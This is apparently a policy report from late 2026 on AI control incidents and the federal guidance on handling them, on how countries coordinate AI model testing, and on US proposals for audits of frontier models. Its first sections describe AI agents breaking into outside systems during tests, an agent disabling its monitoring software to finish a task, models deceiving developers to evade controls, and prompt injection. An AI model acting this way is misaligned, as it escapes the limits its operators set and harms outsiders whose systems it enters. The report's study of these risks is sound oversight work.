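Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that agents acting without authorisation became an urgent problem that summer, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers entered real outside systems during tests. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation.

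The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

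For example, an agent that switches off its monitoring software to finish a coding task faster has probably caused a control incident, even if nobody outside the company notices. If an engineer finds an open internet connection in a test environment before any agent uses it, that is probably a near-miss. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make an agent send out private files, the agencies don't treat this as primarily a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

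The usual federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as violations of security policies or the law. This definition focuses on the target of an incident, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident.

Suppose an AI agent under test breaks into a hospital's server. The hospital's staff have to shut the agent out, find out what it read, and fix the security flaw it used. The developer has to stop the agent, preserve the record of what it did, and check whether other copies are doing the same thing. If the developer looked only for attacks on its own systems, it might find nothing wrong.

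The two categories overlap, since the break-in is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the hospital. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for instance by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm in a way its operator has forbidden.

The agencies don't specify how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they list severity scores as future work. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent disabled a monitor inside a sealed test environment, the incident would meet the guidance's definition but perhaps not the announcement's.

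### Five stages and ten practices

The agencies based the guidance on the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST added a sixth function, "govern", to the framework in 2024, and its general guide to incident response has followed the six functions since April 2025 (NIST (2025)).

| Stage | Practices | Related functions in the Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of staff and the organisation. | Govern, identify, protect |
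| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors. | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity. | Respond |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work. | Recover |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying the government. 10. Sharing information publicly. | Parts of respond and recover |

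Many of the detailed recommendations are marked with a code from the framework. For example, the advice to give an agent access only to what it needs is marked PR.AA-05, the framework's entry on managing access permissions. A company that already follows the framework can use these codes to see which of its existing controls to extend to agents.

The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task and any rules of engagement. A human penetration tester who ignores such rules can lose a job or go to prison, but an agent can't, so the agencies also recommend controls that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. They say developers should let agents reach only approved network addresses where possible, be able to cut them off quickly, and assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

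Monitoring may be the hardest part to get right. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents, because the agents produce too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. They also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and independent auditors to check the controls.

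### Gaps, and the outsiders an agent harms

NIST's IR 8621, its November report on the May workshop, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause. It lists updates to existing guidelines and work on evidence, monitoring, information sharing and who is responsible for what. Suppose a shop's chatbot, built on another company's model, reveals one customer's address to another. The shop may hold the record of the conversation, but only the model's developer can retrain the model, so neither can deal with the incident alone.

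Evidence can also disappear quickly. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) advises companies to plan how to preserve prompts, outputs, an agent's memory and its record of the tools it used. It also recommends that companies add AI to their existing incident plan instead of writing a separate one, since the same event may involve security, privacy and copyright.

The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents. A December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), criticised it for leaving victims exposed. However, Practice 8 is about coordinating with affected parties, and the agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for third parties to report incidents.

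The criticism is still reasonable because the guidance is voluntary. If an agent gets into a hospital's server, the hospital can't require the developer to share its logs, though it may need them urgently. If the agent read patients' records, a hospital in the EU generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the data protection authority. The developer may also not know that the incident happened. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

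### Voluntary notice and legal duties

Companies often keep quiet about incidents that could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. The FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a criminal group that extorted money from hacked organisations, and found that only about 20% of the group's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement.

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement starts only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. In the meantime, CISA has expanded its reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

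Several AI laws already require reports or soon will. The table compares them with the October guidance and the closest cybersecurity rules.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 guidance (US) | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incidents | No legal deadline |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
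| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of digital products | Flaws under active attack and severe security incidents | 24 hours |
| Critical infrastructure law (US, not yet in effect) | Companies in critical infrastructure | Major cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments |

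Legal duties to report mostly apply after serious harm. In California, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that entered another company's server and hurt nobody under either rule.

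The EU's Code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and signatories must report these within five days. But like the AI Act, it may not cover models still in testing.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can leave too little time for analysis, and that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. Both points are reasonable, though regulators can partly solve the deadline problem by accepting a brief initial notice and a fuller report later, as the Code does. Overlapping duties are another problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and state AI laws add more.

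Near-misses are better suited to voluntary reporting, because they are numerous and companies can easily hide them. Since 1976, pilots and other American aviation staff have been able to send reports of near-misses to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. AI developers have no comparable protection. The Forum also worries that badly designed rules could turn an informal warning between companies into something they must report to the government.

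## How countries coordinate their testing

AI companies sell the same models in many countries, so governments often have the same questions about them. Testing together can save effort and catch mistakes, but governments have to agree on how to test and, eventually, trust one another's results.

If Canada and Japan both want to know whether a model can attack software, they could start by agreeing on vocabulary, so that "red teaming" means the same thing in both countries' reports. They could then agree on methods, such as how many attempts the model gets, and run a joint test to see whether their scores match. Accepting a Canadian result without repeating the test would be a bigger step for Japan, because its officials would have to rely on a laboratory they don't control. A binding agreement would be harder still, because both countries would have to promise to require the test or act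 on its results.

| Level | Example in AI | Example in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terms | CVE numbers for software flaws |
| Shared methods | The international network's guidance on automated tests | The Common Criteria evaluation method |
| Joint tests | The network's exercises, and British and American tests before release | Joint trial evaluations among Common Criteria countries |
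| Acceptance of results | Nothing yet for frontier models | The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement |
| Binding agreement | The AI Act, within the EU | The Cyber Resilience Act, within the EU |

Countries can test AI models together before they publish shared testing methods. The United Kingdom and the United States did so more than a year before their network published any.

### The international network and its joint tests

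Nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it was building on a statement of intent released in Seoul that May.

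The group dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members have published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Languages | Tasks | Largest reported disagreement |
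|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | English, with 14 languages in one American test | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 9 points between institutes |
| Languages, February 2025 | All ten members, with the US contributing only to the hacking tests | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten | Harmful requests, hacking | 19% of answers, between human and AI graders |
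| Agents, July 2025 | All members except the US | Unnamed | Nine | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 41% of tasks, between human and AI graders |

The pilot is the best evidence of how much results can differ between governments, because three institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same model. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the three shared their code and logs to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the corrections.

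The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The American score was 82.7, Singapore's was 77.5 and Britain's was 73.3. The stated margins of error for the American and British scores were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions. None of the institutes had made a mistake, but they had in effect measured different things, and an official who saw only one score would not have known.

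In the exercise on languages, members avoided this problem by having Singapore run the main tests for everyone. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in the languages they knew. On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

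An AI grader marked the model's answers first, and people then disagreed with it most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15%). Typically, the grader had accepted an answer because it included a warning, even though the model went on to give the harmful information.

National law also made a test prompt invalid. The prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem has been out of copyright since 2016.

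For this exercise, the UK ran the hacking tests, which included 40 practice break-ins with ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members saved time compared with the pilot by agreeing on the instructions beforehand. But when one institute runs a test for everyone, the others don't learn whether they would have got the same score.

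The exercise on agents had the same limitation in its tests for fraud and leaks, which Singapore again ran for the group. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models handled an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks safely. These rates were well below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so a 46% pass rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

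Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected this was only because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two other models with the same settings, then each changed different settings. Most changes had little effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process helped it solve almost no extra tasks. These results seem to contradict the pilot, but the models may have been too weak for the settings to matter on the harder tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that a low text limit could hold back a more capable model. They also found faults in the test computers in 13% to 40% of the failed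 tasks, which may have lowered the scores.

Two members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute, have since jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday work, such as customer service, when nobody is attacking them (*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). They chose this narrower question because agents in the larger exercise had struggled with harmless requests that involved sensitive data.

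### British and American tests before release

In April 2024, the UK and US signed an agreement to work together on testing. That autumn, their AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. According to NIST, the institutes had limited time with o1 and shared their findings with OpenAI before the launch.

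The British and American AI safety institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests of OpenAI's o1 instead of repeating each other's work. This lets two small teams cover more ground in the time a developer allows, but makes it harder for them to check each other's results. If the British institute finds that a model is poor at one set of hacking exercises and the American institute finds it good at another, the difference may come from the exercises. As a compromise, both institutes could run a small part of each test.

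The two institutes also wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends to other evaluators.

### What the network has agreed

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should:

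- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best or typical performance;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- include estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic;
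- consider different languages and cultures.

Testers are unlikely to object to any of these rules. The rules would not have prevented the 9-point gap in the pilot, though the one on explaining methods would have made the cause of the gap easier to find.

Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, or how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it. They also couldn't agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A fixed template would make reports easier to compare but might not suit every kind of test.

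Three members have since published proposed answers. Canada's institute favours openness except for sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. France's institute suggests starting with cheap tests and working out in advance which results would change a decision. Singapore's institute addresses the testing of whole products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

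The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific than the list of agreed points, but it covers only automated tests, mainly of model capabilities. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, propensity tests and how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents. Governments have therefore agreed on methods for the type of test that is easiest to standardise. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

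### How countries accept each other's security certificates

Common Criteria, the scheme for certifying the security of products, shows how countries can accept one another's test results. In 1998, five countries signed the first arrangement to recognise one another's certificates, and about thirty now belong to its successor. If a Canadian laboratory evaluates a printer and the Canadian government certifies it, Japan accepts that the evaluation was done properly, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for another one.

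Some members issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Those that issue certificates must use qualified laboratories and let experts from other members inspect their work periodically. A member can refuse a certificate on grounds such as national security, and accepting one doesn't oblige a government to buy the product.

Members originally recognised evaluations up to EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, but they still recognise evaluations up to EAL4 if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile, meaning one written by an international group.

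Member countries narrowed recognition because certificates at the same evaluation assurance level (EAL) could mean different things. Vendors often wrote their own security claims, and evaluations at higher levels depend more on the laboratory's judgement. Shared protection profiles were meant to make results comparable. Fortinet's log server, for example, has an EAL4+ certificate from Canada but no protection profile, so other members need to recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2, plus the added requirement on handling flaws.

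A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise higher assurance levels for products such as smart cards. Their laboratories and chip makers met regularly to compare attack techniques and agree on how to rate them, and this familiarity with one another's methods can justify more trust than a general treaty can.

### What an AI arrangement would need first

An equivalent for AI would need a test precise enough that different laboratories get nearly the same result. The pilot suggests that countries would have to specify the instructions, the limits on reasoning, the tools and the scoring software as well as the benchmark, as a protection profile does for a type of product. They could then send the same model to several laboratories and accept results only from those whose scores agreed within a set margin.

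Countries that want to rely on each other's test results would need a way to inspect laboratories and a way to handle secret tests. Japan, for example, can't easily judge an American result if the questions are classified. The United States might share the questions with a few close allies, but a wider arrangement would probably have to exclude the most sensitive tests. Members would also have to identify the exact version of the model tested, including its safeguards, because a company may offer a different version in each country.

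It is easier for countries to accept each other's test scores than to agree on how to respond to them. For example, Canada and Japan could both accept that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises, but only one of them might consider that too dangerous. An agreement to accept each other's scores would still save developers from repeating tests, even if it covered nothing else.

Under the EU's AI Act, certifiers from outside the EU can assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same requirements as European certifiers. This provision doesn't cover tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

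### International standards and American dominance

SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, has made the most progress on vocabulary. Its ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning", and other standards can reuse these definitions. The committee's documents on testing describe shared methods but don't oblige any country to accept another's results.

American officials want to cooperate on this work, but the US centre's mission also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised to keep advocating for US interests there.

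These aims are compatible when American work is useful to others. The network based its guidance largely on AI 800-2, NIST's draft on benchmarks, and members have used British and Singaporean software to run their tests. The United States can gain influence by offering good drafts early, including through NIST's zero drafts.

A country that pushes too hard for its own standard can fail, because an ISO draft generally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. In the 2010s the NSA proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Experts from several countries, including American allies, suspected that the agency might know of a hidden weakness in them, partly because of the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. Nobody publicly demonstrated a weakness, but the ISO encryption committee dropped both methods in 2018. An AI test that other countries see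 as a way to promote American models could meet the same resistance, even if it is technically sound.

### Advice from five cybersecurity agencies

Smaller groups of allies can often agree faster. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents. These countries have shared intelligence for decades, and in 2024 their agencies published joint advice on deploying AI systems securely.

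Guidance like this coordinates countries at the level of shared methods. A company that operates in all five countries gets one set of advice instead of five, but the agencies don't test its AI agents together or accept one another's findings. The guidance also includes New Zealand, the only one of the five that is outside the testing network and takes no part in its joint exercises.

### Voluntary rules for states in cyberspace

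Governments have also tried to agree on their own behaviour. The UN's eleven voluntary norms come from a 2015 report by experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The norms include not attacking another country's computer emergency response teams and responding when a country under attack asks for help. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021.

Compliance has been poor where outsiders can see it. On December 23, 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies responsibility.

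The norm on software flaws is that states should encourage responsible reporting and share information about fixes. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted British hospitals. The US government later published its criteria for deciding which flaws to disclose.

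Since September 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A few months later, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to Log4j's developers, which is roughly what the norm for disclosing flaws encourages.

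The norms may still have an effect despite these cases. An attack that a government decides against leaves no record, so nobody knows how many there would have been without the norms. The UN agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum on the subject, but the forum has no power to inspect or punish anyone. Claims about AI models are easier to check, since a second laboratory can repeat a test if it has access to the model.

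### Talks between the United States and China

The two countries with the most advanced models have started to talk about AI risks but have written down very little. The table separates the published texts from what officials said.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 25–26 | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Written, in separate texts from the two governments |
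| September | Use of the term "super intelligence" | Claimed by the White House, but absent from the Chinese sentence on the dialogue |
| November 10 | Exchanging best practices for testing models before release | An American expectation, in a speech |
| November 20 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An American official's account, in a television interview |

The September texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI" where China's State Council wrote "AI", though each presumably understands the other's term. The White House had said that the leaders agreed on the new term, "SI", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

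The sentences on the channel don't define an incident or specify how quickly one country must warn the other. It is unclear, for instance, whether China would have to report a stolen model or an agent that broke into an American company during a test. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. This seems right, because a channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

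US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release. The Straits Times reported this in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a week before the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen. Exchanging methods, if it happens, would fall well short of a joint test, which would be awkward because the US testing centre has a mission of looking for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models.

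After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

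An earlier deal between the United States and China on hacking gives some idea of what a written promise can achieve. On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies, and they set up a hotline for disputes over cybercrime. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply by mid-2016, but the decline had begun about a year before the deal. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The promise was at least specific enough to support that accusation, while it would be difficult to accuse either country of violating anything the two have published on AI.

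## What think tanks and legislators propose, and what governments adopted

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to test a frontier model before release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would change this, and think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies had offered competing proposals. Most of these bills and proposals would have someone outside the company check its models, but they differ on who should do it and whether a bad result should stop a release.

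### A regulator that can block a model

The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Officials would have to disclose each use, and companies could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule it. These limits would apply whichever law officials relied on, so an administration could not avoid them by using export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

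Cybersecurity rules for medical devices offer a precedent for regulating AI. Since 2023 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to refuse an internet-connected device if its maker has no plan for finding and fixing security flaws. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because it would have to judge a product with thousands of uses, while the FDA reviews devices with a known purpose, such as pacemakers.

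Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a regulator of this kind in September 2025. Under their bill, developers could not deploy an advanced system until they complied with a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, supports the bill. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomes the requirement that Congress receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

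Opponents fear that officials would delay harmless products or use their power to punish political enemies. Supporters reply that the government is already holding back models, with fewer limits than a law would impose. This is a good argument for writing down the procedure, but a regulator that must approve every model also needs a pass mark, and testers have not agreed on one.

Companies' positions also change, and licensing is easier for a company to support when it expects to get a licence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, when it had few serious competitors.

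### Licensed private auditors

A government without enough testers of its own could license private ones, much as NIST accredits laboratories to test encryption products. The FRONTIER Act would do this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

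The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places more duties on richer developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to judge whether its safety measures were good enough, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not do.

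The measures would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The July summary gives no method for weighing the two, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about a model that speeds up drug research but slightly raises the chance that someone starts an epidemic.

AVERI, a research institute, is one of the main advocates of outside audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in 2026. Its funders include philanthropists and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and audits for AI products and would gain if audits became compulsory. AVERI does not sell audits itself.

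The usual objection is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the Commerce Department license the auditors and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on their independence. Anthropic's competing draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

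A rule about payment doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who reports unfavorable findings. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would probably help more. Random assignment would be hard with only a few qualified firms, but a fund would be fairly easy to add to either bill.

### A stronger government testing centre

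Others would give the job to CAISSI, the government's own testing centre, which was called CAISI when most of these proposals appeared. In 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises this plan because the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed a deadline. A developer would therefore benefit if the centre was short of staff.

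A bill from Representative George Whitesides would let the centre ask developers how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, including work that no human reviews, according to his office. The centre's tests before release would also have to cover a model's ability to do AI research on its own.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and before they sell them. The earlier tests would cover internal use, the stage at which several models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The EU's rules may miss this stage.

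Britain tried something similar with telecommunications equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened and funded a centre near Oxford where staff with British security clearances examined its products. A board led by a senior British intelligence official later supervised the work. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering faults and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. Huawei's funding did not prevent this criticism, probably because British officials oversaw the staff and the board published its findings.

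The main obstacle is hiring staff when AI companies pay so well, and some testers might hope to work for those companies later. Supporters can reply that the British government has recruited technical researchers for UK AISI, and that a fee on developers could fund better salaries.

### Protection from lawsuits

Congress or the states could also reward testing instead of requiring it. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, under which a developer could earn a certificate from an approved private body and use it as a defence if someone sued over harm from the model. Supporters argue that developers now have little idea what a court would consider reasonable care. They say certification would make this clear, and that private bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature could.

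The SAFETY Act, a federal law passed in 2002, works in a similar way. Congress worried that fear of lawsuits after an attack would stop companies from selling anti-terrorism products, so the law lets the Department of Homeland Security review a product and limit its seller's liability. The security company FireEye won this protection for some of its products in 2015. Ohio's legal defence for businesses that follow a cybersecurity standard is a milder form of this protection.

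If a model were wrongly certified, the people it harmed would bear the losses. Private certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. Legislators could reduce both problems by denying the defence to companies that hid evidence or acted recklessly, but developers would then get less of the certainty meant to attract them. SB 813 did not pass in 2025.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's server, for example, the hospital would have a clearer claim for damages.

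### Keeping the tests voluntary

The James Madison Institute and other free-market groups think CAISSI's voluntary agreements are enough. The Trump administration has mostly taken this view too, despite the episode with Anthropic, and has added new pledges. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

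- by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies promised to hire auditors within a month, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework also became widely used without a general legal duty to follow it.

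The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan. A company could hire an auditor in December and have no results for a long time. Supporters of the accord can answer that Congress could legislate if the companies break their promises, as Parliament did when manufacturers ignored Britain's code for internet-connected devices. Congress would then have some experience of AI audits to draw on.

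### The proposals in Congress

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles instead of a bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

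| Proposal | Who would write the test or standard | Who would run the test | What failure would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers write their own frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The developer could not release the model |
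| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block the release |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with other agencies | Independent auditors before release, and government and independent experts continuously | The developer could not release the model |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It alone would let CAISSI enforce limits on how fast developers' models gain capabilities. They see the 18-month delay as the act's biggest problem, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

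The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed emergency procedure. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for up to 90 days, which can continue only with a new finding. If the developer objects, the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer can then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

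These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration probably couldn't use export controls for this purpose, but it could still impose them for another stated reason, such as the risk that a model would reach a foreign government.

Anthropic's draft would also limit emergency action. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has an interest in such limits, since the government forced its best models offline in June. The company replied that the draft contains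 policies it had publicly advocated since June.

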